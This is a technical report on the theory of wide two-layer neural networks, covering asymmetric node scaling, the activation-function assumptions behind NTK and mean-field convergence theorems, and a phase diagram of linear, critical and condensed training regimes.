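With a single output factor, the neurons either all freeze in the limit or all move. Caron, Ayed and colleagues (2025), in *Over-parameterised Shallow Neural Networks with Asymmetrical Node Scaling*, give each neuron its own factor and obtain global convergence and a form of feature learning together. Their network is

f(x) = Σ_i √λ_i a_i σ(w_i·x/√d), with λ_i = g/N + (1 − g) p_i.

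The numbers p_i are non-negative, do not increase with i and add up to 1 (after a small rescaling at finite width). The constant g (γ in the paper) lies between 0 and 1. At g = 1, every neuron has the usual factor 1/√N. At smaller g, some neurons have a factor that does not shrink with width.

One of the paper's choices is p_i = 6/(π²i²). With g = 1/2 and 10,000 neurons, the first neuron has a factor of 0.55, while most have about 0.007. Only the first 77 neurons get more than half of their λ_i from the unequal part.

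The convergence theorem applies to every g above 0. It trains only the input weights and fixes the output weights at random signs. The activation must be analytic, must not be a polynomial and must have bounded first and second derivatives; a separate theorem covers ReLU. No two inputs may be parallel. Let κ be the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel matrix at g = 1. For a fixed input dimension, once the width exceeds order n⁴/(κ⁴g²δ), the loss satisfies

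L(t) ≤ e^(−gκt/2) L(0)

at all times, with probability at least 1 − δ. A similar result holds for gradient descent with small enough steps.

The proof splits the kernel matrix into a part from g/N and a part from the p_i. The g/N part is an average over all neurons and barely changes, because the average movement of a neuron is at most of order N^(−1/2). Its smallest eigenvalue stays above gκ/4. The part from the p_i can change a lot, but it is always positive semidefinite, so adding it cannot lower the smallest eigenvalue. The kernel can therefore change during training without preventing convergence.

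Caron and colleagues measure feature learning by the relative change in the hidden responses, weighting each neuron by λ_i. For activations with a positive derivative everywhere, such as the sigmoid, they prove that this change does not vanish with width if g is below 1. The change is already present at the training inputs after one step of gradient descent. The theorem also assumes that the initial output is exactly zero and that the labels are continuous random variables independent of the initial weights.

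The scheme has a lower guaranteed training rate and needs a wider network. Reducing g from 1 to 0.1 cuts the guaranteed rate tenfold and raises the required width a hundredfold. The initial kernel also remains random at infinite width, so networks with different seeds follow different kernels.

The feature learning is also narrower than at α = 1. Neuron i moves by at most order √λ_i, so most neurons still freeze as N grows. For example, if p_i = 1/K for the first K neurons and zero for the rest, the model is the sum of an ordinary network with K neurons and a very wide lazy network. The wide part guarantees that the model fits the data, while the K neurons learn features. Caron and colleagues acknowledge that their definition requires only that the features change, not that they become useful for prediction.

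In their experiments, the benefit depended on the task. They trained networks with 2,000 neurons on 100 examples from a target that was a single ReLU neuron in ten dimensions. Training error was nearly zero under all the scalings, but test error was much lower with the unequal scalings than with g = 1. On MNIST and CIFAR, g = 1 gave the best test accuracy as long as the network kept all its neurons.

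Unequal scales helped when the experimenters removed neurons after training. The theory explains this for a linear network, where neuron i carries on average a fraction λ_i of the learned function. In the limit of large width, keeping only the 10 per cent of neurons with the largest scales loses about 90 per cent of the function at g = 1, 45 per cent at g = 1/2 and almost nothing at g = 0, a case the convergence theorem does not cover.

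## Which activation functions the proofs cover

Smooth, bounded activation functions such as tanh satisfy the hypotheses of most theorems about the scaling exponent α, while ReLU satisfies those of fewer theorems. The table below lists the hypotheses of the main results, including two results that are new in this report. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2021) classifies the parameterisations of deep networks. *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (Vaintrob and Hänni, 2026) studies Bayesian learning at α = 1. Bayesian learning weights random networks by how well they fit the data instead of training one network.

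| Result | Exponent | Activation class | ReLU included? | Data assumption | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacot and colleagues | 1/2 | Lipschitz, twice differentiable, bounded second derivative | no | finite dataset | finite |
| Du and colleagues | 1/2 | ReLU | yes | inputs of length 1, no two parallel | unlimited |
| Sirignano and Spiliopoulos | 1/2 | smooth, bounded | no | finite dataset | finite |
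| Yu and Spiliopoulos | between 1/2 and 1 | infinitely differentiable, bounded | no | finite dataset | finite |
| Mei and colleagues | 1 | bounded, with smooth average forces between neurons | no | inputs from a distribution, bounded labels | finite |
| Chizat and Bach | 1 | homogeneous and differentiable, or smooth and bounded | not directly | a technical condition on level sets | unlimited, if training converges |
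| Golikov | any power law | real-analytic, asymptotically linear | no | continuous distribution | fixed number of steps |
| Luo and colleagues | any except 1 | ReLU | yes | finite dataset, last input always 1 | unlimited |
| Yang and Hu | one per layer | tanh or a smoothed ReLU | no | fixed sequence of examples | fixed number of steps |
| Vaintrob and Hänni | 1 | bounded, Lipschitz, non-polynomial | no | all inputs with entries ±1 | no training |

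A Lipschitz function is one whose slope never exceeds some constant. Boundedness and smoothness of the activation help to prove that an infinite-width limit exists. The limiting network's ability to fit arbitrary labels depends on whether the activation is a polynomial.

### Boundedness and the size of single neurons

At α = 1, the average over neurons describes the network well only if no single neuron dominates the average. Suppose the average absolute error on the training examples never exceeds 1, the inputs have length 1, and a neuron starts with output weight a = 1 and input weights w of length 1. If |σ| ≤ 1, a changes at a rate of at most 1, so |a| ≤ 1 + t after time t. For ReLU, a changes at a rate of at most |w| and w at a rate of at most |a|, so both can grow like e^t.

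By time 5, the neuron contributes at most 6/10,000 = 0.0006 to the output of a 10,000-neuron network in the bounded case. For ReLU, the same estimate allows e^10/10,000, or about 2.2, which is more than the whole output may need to be. For σ(z) = z², the estimate allows infinite growth in finite time. A neuron that starts at a = 1 and |w| = √2 obeys at worst da/dt = 2a², whose solution 1/(1 − 2t) becomes infinite at t = 1/2. These are worst cases, since errors normally shrink during training, but a proof has to exclude them.

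The activation function does not have to be bounded if the initial weights are sub-Gaussian, meaning that large weights are at least as rare as under some Gaussian distribution. Under this condition, Petit, Poon and Peyré (2026), in *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models*, prove that the mean-field equation has a unique solution whenever the activation has a bounded and Lipschitz derivative. This includes smooth relatives of ReLU such as GELU and SiLU, which grow linearly. Chizat and Bach's version instead requires some or all of the initial weights to lie in a bounded region, which excludes the Gaussian weights that most practitioners use.

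The proofs need the condition on the tails because neurons with large weights are more sensitive to errors. For a neuron at distance r from the origin, the velocity can change by up to a constant times (1 + r) per unit of displacement. Grönwall's inequality then bounds the growth of its errors by a factor of roughly e^(rt). With Gaussian weights, the average of e^(rt) over all neurons is finite at every time t. If the probability of a weight of size r fell only like e^(−r), this average would be infinite from t = 1 onwards.

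### Smoothness and uniqueness

If the velocity field in the mean-field equation is Lipschitz, two neurons that start close stay close for a while, and each starting point leads to exactly one path. A jump in the velocity can break both properties. In the equation dz/dt = sign(z), two particles that start a millionth apart on opposite sides of zero separate at speed 2, so no constant K works in the coupling argument.

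The derivative of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, but this is harmless in the kernel regime. Jacot and colleagues use the activation's bounded second derivative to show that a small change in a neuron's input changes σ′ only slightly. For ReLU, σ′ changes by 1 or not at all, but Du and colleagues showed that few neurons' inputs cross zero when no neuron moves far. In an average over neurons, changing every term slightly has about the same effect as changing a few terms completely. Jacot and colleagues expected their theorem to hold without the smoothness assumption, and their proof that the initial kernel converges requires only a Lipschitz activation.

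Luo and colleagues extend the ReLU result to every exponent below 1. With initial weights of order one, they bound the relative movement of the weights over unlimited training time by a constant times

N^(−(1−α)) log N.

The bound has the same power of N as the counting argument, and its logarithmic factor does not affect the limit. The factor does matter at realistic widths. With α = 3/4 and 10,000 neurons, it is about 9.2, which raises the bound from 0.1 to 0.92 times the constant. Still, the theorem shows that a frozen limit for α between 1/2 and 1 requires neither the boundedness nor the smoothness that Yu and Spiliopoulos assume.

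Each successive correction in the finite-width expansion involves a higher derivative of σ. The first correction describes how the kernel changes, and since the kernel contains σ′, its rate of change contains σ″. The next correction contains the third derivative. For ReLU, σ″ is zero everywhere except for an infinite spike at the kink, and the third derivative is even more singular. Averaging over random weights may smooth out some of these spikes, but the existing theorem does not establish the sizes of the corrections for ReLU.

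Golikov assumes that σ equals its Taylor series near every point, which is the strongest smoothness assumption in the table. He calls it a technical assumption to simplify the proofs. His example is the "leaky softplus".

σ(z) = log(1 + e^z) − s log(1 + e^(−z)), with a constant s > 0.

This function is close to leaky ReLU, which has slope 1 for positive inputs and s for negative ones. With s = 0.1, the two differ most at z = 0, by 0.62. Replacing σ(z) with σ(100z)/100 reduces the gap to 0.006 and keeps the function analytic. This difference probably would not affect a network's behaviour, but a proof for each smoothed activation does not automatically extend to leaky ReLU itself.

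### Polynomial activations and the rank of the kernel

In the kernel regime, the training error goes to zero for every set of labels only if the limiting kernel matrix is positive definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are positive. With a polynomial activation, the matrix is no longer positive definite once there are enough training examples.

Take σ(z) = z² with independent standard Gaussian weights. The formula for the limiting NTK gives

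Θ∞(x, x′) = |x|²|x′|² + 2(x·x′)² + 4(x·x′)² = |x|²|x′|² + 6(x·x′)².

The first two terms come from training the output weights and the last from training the input weights. The kernel depends on x only through the products x_k x_l of pairs of coordinates. There are d(d + 1)/2 such products in d dimensions, so the rank of the kernel matrix cannot exceed this number, however many examples one adds. This limit is 3 for d = 2 and 55 for d = 10.

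With two inputs, four examples are enough to see the failure. Place them on the unit circle at angles of 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°. The kernel matrix is

| | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 7 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 45° | 4 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 90° | 1 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 135° | 4 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

and its eigenvalues are 16, 6, 6 and 0. The eigenvector for the eigenvalue 0 is (1, −1, 1, −1). If these are the labels and the network starts from zero, the output never moves and the training error stays where it was.

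Increasing the width or the exponent α cannot fix this, because every network with this activation computes a quadratic form in x, and no quadratic form takes these four values at these four points. For a general polynomial activation of degree p, the rank is at most the number of monomials of degree up to p in d variables, which is 286 for p = 3 and d = 10.

Jacot and colleagues prove the converse for inputs of length 1: if σ is Lipschitz and not a polynomial, the limiting NTK is positive definite. Both parts of the NTK are positive semidefinite, so it suffices that the part from training the last layer is positive definite. This part is the average of σ(u)σ(u′) over two correlated Gaussian numbers. Expanding σ in Hermite polynomials, the polynomials that are orthogonal under the Gaussian distribution, turns the average into a power series

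Σ_i c_i² ρ^i,

where ρ is the correlation between u and u′ and c_i are the coefficients of the expansion. A polynomial has finitely many non-zero coefficients, and any other activation has infinitely many. A classical theorem then says which series are good enough. A function of x·x′ is a positive definite kernel on unit spheres of every dimension exactly when its power series has only non-negative coefficients, with infinitely many positive ones at even powers and infinitely many at odd powers.

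Biases, which are trainable constants added to each neuron's input, ensure that both even and odd powers of x·x′ occur. With biases, ρ equals (x·x′ + c)/(1 + c) for some c > 0, and expanding a high power of this expression produces both kinds. Further layers preserve positive definiteness, because a positive definite kernel in one layer makes the Gaussian inputs of the next layer non-degenerate. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025) gives a similar proof for fully connected networks.

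### Opposite inputs and missing biases

A non-polynomial activation function is not enough if the network has no biases. *Generalization error of minimum weighted norm and kernel interpolation* (2020) gives a counterexample of more than d points on the unit sphere and their opposites.

A ReLU network without biases cannot fit every set of labels, because the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z makes f(x) − f(−x) a linear function of x. For example, among the unit vectors in the plane at 0°, 60° and 120°, the middle one is the sum of the other two. The difference f(x) − f(−x) at the middle vector must therefore equal the sum of the differences at the other two. If the labels are +1 at all three points and −1 at their opposites, fitting them would require every difference to be 2, but linearity would require the middle difference to be 4.

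This explains two of the data assumptions in the table. Du and colleagues exclude parallel inputs, including opposite ones. Luo and colleagues fix the last input at 1, which acts as a bias and ensures that two different inputs are never parallel. They still separately assume that the kernel matrix is positive definite instead of deriving it.

Vaintrob and Hänni include biases in their theorems but remark that a network doesn't need them if its activation is neither even nor odd. The logistic sigmoid is a counterexample to this remark for networks with one hidden layer. It is neither even nor odd, but σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1, so without biases f(x) + f(−x) is the same for every x. The network then cannot fit two pairs of opposite inputs, x and −x, whose labels have different sums. This does not affect the theorems, since they include biases.

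### Homogeneity and a conserved quantity

For ReLU, σ(z) = zσ′(z). Multiplying the gradient-flow equation for a neuron's output weight by a, and the equation for its input weights by w, therefore gives the same right-hand side:

a · da/dt = w · dw/dt, so |w|² − a² stays constant during training.

This law holds for each neuron separately, at any width and any exponent, as long as both layers have the same learning rate. For example, a neuron that starts with |w| = 1 and a = 0.6 keeps |w|² − a² = 0.64 throughout training, so |w| never falls below 0.8. Luo and colleagues use the law to show that, when the two layers start at the same scale, |a| never exceeds |w| by more than the initial value of |a|. Their bound holds even when the weights move too far for the kernel to be useful.

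Homogeneity also lets a neuron's direction and size evolve almost separately. Neurons on the same ray from the origin stay on a common ray and keep the ratio of their sizes. This property is why neurons grow exponentially in Chizat and Bach's proof of global convergence. Tanh is not homogeneous, and with a bounded activation only the output weight can drive growth, which happens linearly rather than exponentially.

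### ReLU in the mean-field regime

At α = 1, neurons move by order one and can cross many kinks, so a proof can no longer rely on only a few neurons crossing. Chizat and Bach's theorem covers functions with the same homogeneity as ReLU, but not directly ReLU itself, because their argument requires a derivative everywhere. *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent Training for Two-layer ReLU-networks* (Wojtowytsch, 2020) extends the theorem to ReLU when the distribution of inputs is sufficiently smooth.

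The smoothing comes from averaging over the data. A neuron is active on the half of the input space where w·x is positive. If the inputs are uniform on a circle, turning the neuron by an angle φ changes its activity on a fraction φ/π of them, so its velocity changes in proportion to φ. With n separate training examples, the velocity stays constant until the kink meets an example, then jumps by an amount of order 1/n. Wojtowytsch's condition holds for the uniform distribution on a sphere and for any density that decays fast enough, but fails for every finite dataset.

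One problem remains at w = 0, where a tiny movement can reverse the neuron's direction and make its velocity jump. If every neuron starts with |a| ≤ |w|, counting the bias as part of w, the conserved quantity keeps this true during training. A neuron can then reach w = 0 only if a is also zero, in which case its velocity does not jump. Under these conditions the mean-field equation has exactly one solution. Independent standard Gaussian weights do not meet them, because some neurons start with |a| larger than |w| (about 29 per cent with one input and a bias).

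Wojtowytsch's main theorem replaces the assumption that the distribution of neurons converges with a condition on Ψ, the landscape in which the neurons move. When the initial neurons cover all directions with |a| < |w|, the loss converges to its lowest possible value if and only if Ψ converges to a single limit as time goes to infinity, and this limit must be zero. The theorem applies even if no distribution of neurons attains the lowest loss.

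The proof follows the average squared size of the neurons, M = ∫ |θ|² dρ_t. Moving neurons costs loss, and since the total loss available is finite, M grows more slowly than t. If Ψ converged to something other than zero, some neurons would grow exponentially, as in Chizat and Bach's argument, which contradicts the slow growth of M. For the other half of the argument, take the squared loss with noise-free labels, and write r for the error f(x) − y. Homogeneity gives

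dM/dt = −4 · average of r² − 4 · average of r·y.

If Ψ goes to zero, the errors become uncorrelated with every function a network can represent, and the last term vanishes. If the average of r² then stayed above 0.1, M would fall at a rate of about 0.4 forever, which is impossible because M is positive.

The condition is exact, but nobody has shown that ordinary training satisfies it. Ψ always has limits along sequences of times, but nobody has proved that different sequences give the same limit. The theorem also assumes a Morse–Sard property, which requires the limiting landscape to have a non-zero slope on almost every level set. Wojtowytsch proves this property in dimension 2 and gives evidence that it may fail from dimension 8 on. Without it, a weaker statement holds that assumes the single limit of Ψ is zero.

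Even successful training can be slow. Wojtowytsch notes that, because M grows more slowly than t, the loss cannot fall faster than t^(−4/(d−2)) for general targets in high dimension. For d = 10 this is t^(−1/2), so reducing the loss tenfold takes at least about a hundred times as long. This rate is also far slower than the t^(−2) rate that Glasgow and Bruna require for finite networks to follow the mean-field limit at all times.

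### Results from 2025 and 2026

Besides their local convergence rate for ReLU, Chizat, Colombo and colleagues prove that the underlying equation has a unique solution for all time. They describe each neuron by a direction on the sphere and an adjustable mass. When inputs are uniform on the sphere, the averaged forces are smooth enough that the equation is well defined even if all the mass is in a few directions.

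Their result covers only non-negative mass, meaning neurons whose output weights all have the same sign, and targets that take the same value at x and −x. Allowing both signs would let the network represent any sufficiently smooth target. But positive and negative neurons can cancel, so many pairs of distributions, one for each sign, give the same function, and it is unclear which pair training should approach. In their simulations, networks of 800 neurons reached the target in every run, including runs from starting points that the local theorem does not cover.

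Xodarev states a mean-field limit with added noise for every Lipschitz activation, which would include ReLU. However, a preliminary step assumes that the velocity is locally Lipschitz, which is not true for ReLU with a finite dataset.

Petit and colleagues cover sigmoid, tanh, GELU and SiLU, but not ReLU. Like Chizat and Bach, they assume that training converges and prove that the limit is a global minimum. For every distribution that is not a minimum, they look for an "escape region", a set of neuron positions from which Ψ stays below some −c, with c > 0, as long as the other neurons remain close to that distribution. For a neuron in this region, a² grows by at least 2c per unit of time. If the initial weights cover the whole space, as Gaussian weights do, a positive fraction of neurons is in the region. The average of a² then grows without bound, so the distribution cannot be the limit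 of training.

The hard part is showing that neurons stay in the region. For a bounded activation, the force on the input weights weakens as |w| grows, so a small disturbance might push a neuron with large |w| out. Petit and colleagues found that Chizat and Bach's proof needed a correction here. They added the condition that the disturbance times |w| stays small, and verified it for the standard examples.

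GELU and SiLU behave like ReLU for large inputs, so one version of the argument uses only neurons with large weights, for which these activations are nearly homogeneous. This version requires the input distribution to have a density. A second version allows finite datasets but assumes that a certain function of the input weights has a non-degenerate maximum, which is hard to check in advance. The second version also covers networks with several outputs, for which this kind of global convergence had not been proved before.

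None of these theorems proves the mean-field limit for ReLU on a finite training set, which is the most practical case, or shows that training reaches a global minimum there. The gap in proving that the limit exists seems technical, since a rescaled GELU can approximate ReLU arbitrarily well. Global convergence is less certain, because the missing step concerns how the flow behaves and not just ReLU's kink at zero.

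### Activations that change the limit itself

With σ(z) = z² and fixed output weights of ±1, the mean-field limit at α = 1 is much simpler than for other activations. The input weights of every neuron obey

dw/dt = −2a M w, where M is the average of r_j x_j x_jᵀ over the training examples.

The matrix M is the same for all neurons, so the equation is linear in w, and all neurons with the same a undergo the same linear transformation. If the initial weights are Gaussian, each of the two groups stays Gaussian throughout training, so two d-by-d covariance matrices describe the whole infinite network. The neurons learn features, but each group can only stretch and rotate as a whole and cannot split into separate clusters as ReLU neurons can.

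ReLU and tanh also respond differently to the size of the initial weights. Dividing the input weights of a ReLU network by 100 divides its initial output by 100 and leaves the shape of the function unchanged. The same change puts a tanh network in the range where tanh(z) is almost exactly z, so it starts out nearly linear. For tanh, the limit therefore depends on which layer's weights are small, as well as on the exponent α and the overall initial scale.

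## Scaling the initialisation and learning rate too, and exponents above one

The output factor N^(−α) is one way to control the size of a network's output. Another is to make the initial size of either layer's weights depend on the width N. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Luo and colleagues show that only two combinations of these choices matter, and use them as the coordinates of a phase diagram. Varying α with order-one initial weights traces a single line across this diagram.

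### Reducing three scales to two exponents

Let the output weights start with typical size β1 and the entries of the input weights with typical size β2. Now measure every weight in units of its starting size, so that a_i = β1 ā_i and w_i = β2 w̄_i. Because ReLU is homogeneous, σ(β2 z) = β2 σ(z), and β2 comes out of the activation function:

f(x) = κ Σ_i ā_i σ(w̄_i·x), with κ = N^(−α) β1 β2.

The rescaled weights all start at size 1, but the rescaling also changes the gradient flow. If the two layers share a learning rate, then, with time rescaled as well, the output weights train at rate 1/κ′ and the input weights at rate κ′, where κ′ = β1/β2. Unequal starting sizes are therefore equivalent to unequal learning rates. In these units, output weights that start 100 times smaller than the input weights train 10,000 times as fast.

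The two coordinates are the powers of N in κ and κ′:

κ ~ N^(−γ) and κ′ ~ N^(−γ′).

The exponent γ sets the overall scale of the output, and γ′ measures the imbalance between the layers. With initial weights of order one, γ = α and γ′ = 0. A positive γ′ means the output weights start smaller than the input weights.

Luo and colleagues checked the reduction by initialising the weights in both layers at size 1, N^(−1/2) or N^(−1) and adjusting the output factor to keep γ the same. How far the input weights moved changed with width in nearly the same way in all three cases.

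The reduction fails for tanh, because β2 stays inside the activation function and remains a third independent quantity.

### The linear, critical and condensed regimes

To separate the regimes, Luo and colleagues measure how far the input weights move relative to their initial size. Collect all the input weights in one long vector W and take the largest value over the whole of training of

|W(t) − W(0)| / |W(0)|.

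The output weights do not enter this ratio because the output is linear in them. As long as the input weights stay fixed, the model stays linear however far the output weights move.

The limit of the ratio as N grows defines three regimes:

- In the linear regime it goes to zero. This happens if γ < 1 or γ′ > γ − 1.
- In the condensed regime it goes to infinity. This happens if γ > 1 and γ′ < γ − 1.
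- In the critical regime it is expected to stay of order one. This regime is the boundary between the other two: γ = 1 for γ′ ≤ 0, and γ′ = γ − 1 for γ′ > 0.

Both inequalities come from asking whether the network can fit the data without moving its input weights. If all N contributions have their initial size and the same sign, the output is about Nκ = N^(1−γ). For γ < 1 this is more than large enough to fit the data, so small changes to the weights suffice. For γ > 1 it is too small, and the output weights must grow by a factor of about N^(γ−1). An input weight moves at a speed proportional to its neuron's output weight, so it barely moves if the output weights are still much smaller than the input weights after this growth. That requires κ′N^(γ−1) to vanish, so γ′ > γ − 1.

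For example, a network with 10,000 neurons, no output factor, input weights of size 1 and output weights of size N^(−2), or 10^(−8), has γ = γ′ = 2. The output weights must grow ten-thousandfold to fit the data, but they end at about 0.0001, which is still tiny next to the input weights. The network is in the linear regime even though its initial output is almost zero. Shrinking only the output weights always gives γ = γ′, so it never takes the network out of this regime.

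*Phase Diagram of Initial Condensation for Two-layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) splits the linear regime in two. For γ < 1, all the weights stay close to their initial values, while for γ ≥ 1 and γ′ > γ − 1, only the input weights do.

### How the theorems fix the boundary

Luo and colleagues prove that, in the linear regime and under the earlier assumptions, the kernel stays close to its initial value and the loss decays exponentially. For γ ≤ 1/2, they pair neurons so that the initial output is exactly zero. The earlier bound on the relative movement of the input weights, N^(−(1−α)) log N, holds for every γ < 1 with γ in place of α. When γ′ > γ − 1, a second bound of order N^(γ−1−γ′) log N applies.

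The kernel is no help in the condensed regime, where it can change without limit. The proof there uses the conservation law for ReLU neurons, under which |w|² − a² stays constant. In rescaled weights it implies

|ā_i(t)| ≤ |w̄_i(t)|/κ′ + |ā_i(0)|.

Suppose that some label is at least 1/2 and that training brings the loss down to 1/(32n). Every error is then at most 1/4, so the output at that example is at least 1/4. Let R be the typical length of the rescaled input weights. By the inequality above, the output is at most of order

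Nκ (R²/κ′ + R).

This can reach 1/4 only if R² is at least of order N^(γ−1−γ′) or R is at least of order N^(γ−1). Both exponents are positive in the condensed regime, so R goes to infinity as N does.

This theorem assumes rather than proves that training fits the data, and it does not establish where the weights go. Neither theorem covers the boundary, although the mean-field results apply at γ = 1, γ′ = 0.

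Luo and colleagues also located the boundary by experiment. They trained networks with 1,000 to 40,000 neurons on four one-dimensional data points and plotted the relative movement of the input weights against width on logarithmic axes. The exponents at which the slope changed sign lay close to the predicted lines. The same held for networks trained to output the digit shown in an MNIST image as a number.

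### Standard initialisations and the two meanings of "Xavier"

With the input dimension d held fixed, the common rules for initial weights have these exponents:

| Rule | Output factor | Size of output weights | Size of input weights | γ | γ′ | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTK | N^(−1/2) | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | linear |
| LeCun and He | 1 | N^(−1/2) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | linear |
| Mean-field | N^(−1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | critical |
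| Glorot ("Xavier") | 1 | N^(−1/2) | N^(−1/2) | 1 | 0 | critical |

Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio proposed the last rule, known as Xavier initialisation, in 2010. It gives each weight a variance of 2 divided by the total number of inputs and outputs of its layer. The output layer has N inputs and one output, so its weights have size √(2/(N+1)). The hidden layer has d inputs and N outputs, so its weights have size √(2/(N+d)). With d = 784, as for MNIST, and N = 10,000, these sizes are 0.0141 and 0.0136. Both shrink like N^(−1/2) once N is much larger than d, so their product shrinks like 1/N.

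A wide ReLU network initialised with Glorot's rule is therefore a mean-field network. Rescaling both layers to size 1 also turns a learning rate that does not depend on width into one proportional to N, which is the mean-field rate.

Sirignano and Spiliopoulos use "Xavier initialization" differently, to mean the output factor 1/√N with order-one weights in both layers, which is the NTK row of the table. This factor matches the size of the output weights under Glorot's rule, but the input weights don't shrink with N as they do under that rule. Theorems about "Xavier" networks may therefore describe frozen features in one paper and moving features in another.

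The symbol γ is similarly ambiguous. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (Xu, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) uses it both for the coordinate of the phase diagram and for the exponent of a single layer's initial weights. In the second sense, it assigns the Xavier family the value 1/2. When there is no output factor and the layers' initial weights are equally small, the coordinate γ is twice the single-layer exponent.

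The LeCun and He rules lead to even less feature movement than the NTK scaling if both layers share a learning rate and training follows gradient flow. Changes in the output weights produce nearly all of the change in the network's output, and power counting gives a movement of order N^(−3/2) for the input weights. At N = 10,000, that is one part in a million, compared with one per cent for the NTK scaling.

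### Training above α = 1

The estimate that weights move by N^(α−1) fails above α = 1 because it assumes a constant kernel. For ReLU, a neuron's contribution is proportional to |a| times |w|. When both start at the same scale, they grow together, so each has to grow only by the square root of that estimate, N^((α−1)/2). At α = 2 with 10,000 neurons, each grows by a factor of 100 instead of 10,000.

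Because ReLU networks are homogeneous, moving part of the output factor into the weights turns a network with α > 1 into a mean-field network whose weights start at size N^(−(α−1)/2). With α = 2 and N = 10,000, the starting size is 0.01. An exponent above 1 is therefore equivalent to starting a mean-field network with weights near zero, and closer to zero the wider the network is.

Zero is a saddle point of the loss. If all weights are zero, neither layer receives a gradient, because each layer's gradient is proportional to the other layer's weights. Near zero the gradients are small, and the weights grow at a speed proportional to their own size. In units where the growth rate is 1, they need a time of about

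((α − 1)/2) log N

to become large enough to fit the data. This is 4.6 for α = 2 and N = 10,000, and it doubles at 100 million neurons. Until then the loss hardly changes. (The right learning rate for this clock is η ~ N^α, which is smaller than N^(2α−1) above α = 1 and agrees with it at α = 1.)

*Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2025) finds the same logarithmic delay in a simpler model, a linear predictor whose coefficients are products of trainable weights. The loss stays on a plateau for a time proportional to the logarithm of one over the initial scale. The coefficients then rise from near zero one after another, because each has its own growth rate.

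In the earlier example with the identity activation, training at α = 1 stretched the round cloud of neurons by a factor of only 1.55. At α = 2 with 10,000 neurons, the average of a·w must reach 10,000, so training must stretch the cloud by a factor of 141 in one direction and squeeze it to 0.007 of its original width in the other.

All of this concerns gradient training. Bayesian learning at exponents above 1 has no path to follow and so no saddle to escape.

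### Condensation onto few directions

When inputs have more than one dimension, the growth also selects directions. During the long wait, the output is close to zero and the errors are close to −y, so all neurons respond to the same fixed signal. If this signal favours a few directions, neurons gather around them. This is condensation. ReLU neurons with the same direction act as one, since for any positive c

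a_1 ReLU(c w·x) + a_2 ReLU(w·x) = (c a_1 + a_2) ReLU(w·x).

A condensed wide network can therefore compute the same function as a much narrower one.

For ReLU networks, the evidence for condensation at infinite width comes from simulations. Luo and colleagues fitted four points in one dimension with 1,000 neurons and γ′ = 0. At γ = 1/2, the fitted curve was jagged and the neurons ended almost where they had started. At γ = 1, the curve was smooth, like a cubic spline. At γ = 1.75, it was close to straight lines between the points, and the neurons with sizeable contributions had gathered around a few directions.

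They then repeated the experiment with 1,000, 10,000 and a million neurons. As width grew, the clusters became tighter in the condensed regime, while clustering hardly changed on the critical line. MNIST networks with up to 250,000 neurons behaved similarly, but for these they could plot only the projection of each neuron's direction onto one fixed axis. Neurons might look clustered in that projection without being clustered in all 784 dimensions.

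Maennel and colleagues (2018) proved early alignment for ReLU, but with the width fixed and the initial weights going to zero. While the output is near zero, a neuron with positive output weight turns towards a direction that maximises the average of y_i σ(w·x_i), and one with negative output weight turns towards a minimum. The set of examples on which the neuron is active changes as it turns, so there can be several maxima and minima. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for one-dimensional inputs with a bias and any fixed errors, except in degenerate cases, n training points give at most 4n such directions, however many neurons there are.

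Condensation is usually strongest early and weakens as the network fits the data. Xu, Zhang and Zhou trained 100 ReLU neurons on a sum of four ReLU functions, starting from weights of size 0.0001. The neurons first gathered around a few directions, then spread to more. Neurons that were inactive on every training input never moved.

A condensed network may also get stuck for a while. If all gradients of a narrow network are zero at some setting of its parameters, splitting one of its neurons into copies gives a wider network with the same output and gradients that are also zero. In repeated runs at several widths, Xu, Zhang and Zhou found that networks lingered at similar loss values, although wider ones spent more time at low values. They also cite an example by Boursier and Flammarion in which early alignment harms the final fit, so condensation is not always an advantage.

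### How the activation changes the early stage

For smooth activation functions σ, Chen and colleagues prove that early condensation happens and identify its direction. They assume that σ(0) = 0, σ′(0) = 1 and the first two derivatives are bounded. Both tanh and 2·SiLU meet these conditions. The network has no output factor, so the scaling comes entirely from the small initial weights.

In the condensed regime, γ > 1 and γ′ < γ − 1 then force the input weights to start below N^(−1/2). For such small inputs σ(z) is almost exactly z, and as long as the output is near zero, each neuron follows

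da/dt = w·z and dw/dt = a z, where z is the average of y_i x_i over the training examples.

The sum of a and the component of w along z grows like e^(|z|t), while the difference between them shrinks. The components of w perpendicular to z do not change. After the weights have grown by a factor of 100, nearly every input vector points along z or against it. Chen and colleagues prove that, as N grows, the fraction of the total length of W that lies along this line approaches 1. Unlike the ReLU theorem of Luo and colleagues, this result does not assume that training fits the data. It covers only the initial stage, before the output becomes large enough to change the errors.

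The imbalance between the layers determines how long condensation takes. If γ′ ≥ 0, the input weights start at least as large as the output weights and cannot grow noticeably until the output weights catch up. The theorem gives a condensation time of at least ((γ − γ′ − 1)/8) log N, up to a constant. If γ′ < 0, the large output weights immediately push the small input weights along z. The input weights exceed their initial size after a time of order N^(γ′), which is about 0.025 for γ′ = −0.4 and N = 10,000. Chen and colleagues trained tanh networks with 50,000 to 1.6 million neurons and recorded when alignment with z peaked. This time was roughly linear in log N for γ′ = 0 and roughly a power of N for γ′ = −0.4.

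Near-linearity at zero thus replaces homogeneity. For large initial weights, Chen and colleagues instead need σ to have different slopes at plus and minus infinity, so that it resembles leaky ReLU for large inputs. Under this condition, which SiLU meets but tanh does not, their theorem gives the linear regime the same boundary as for ReLU. They only conjecture that the relative movement stays of order one on the critical line.

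A network with order-one weights and the output factor N^(−2) has γ = 2 and γ′ = 0, and so does a network with no output factor and weights of size N^(−1). The two are equivalent for ReLU. For tanh, only the second starts out nearly linear, and the theorem does not apply to the first. The phase diagram for smooth activations therefore requires small initial weights, and a large α in the output factor is not enough.

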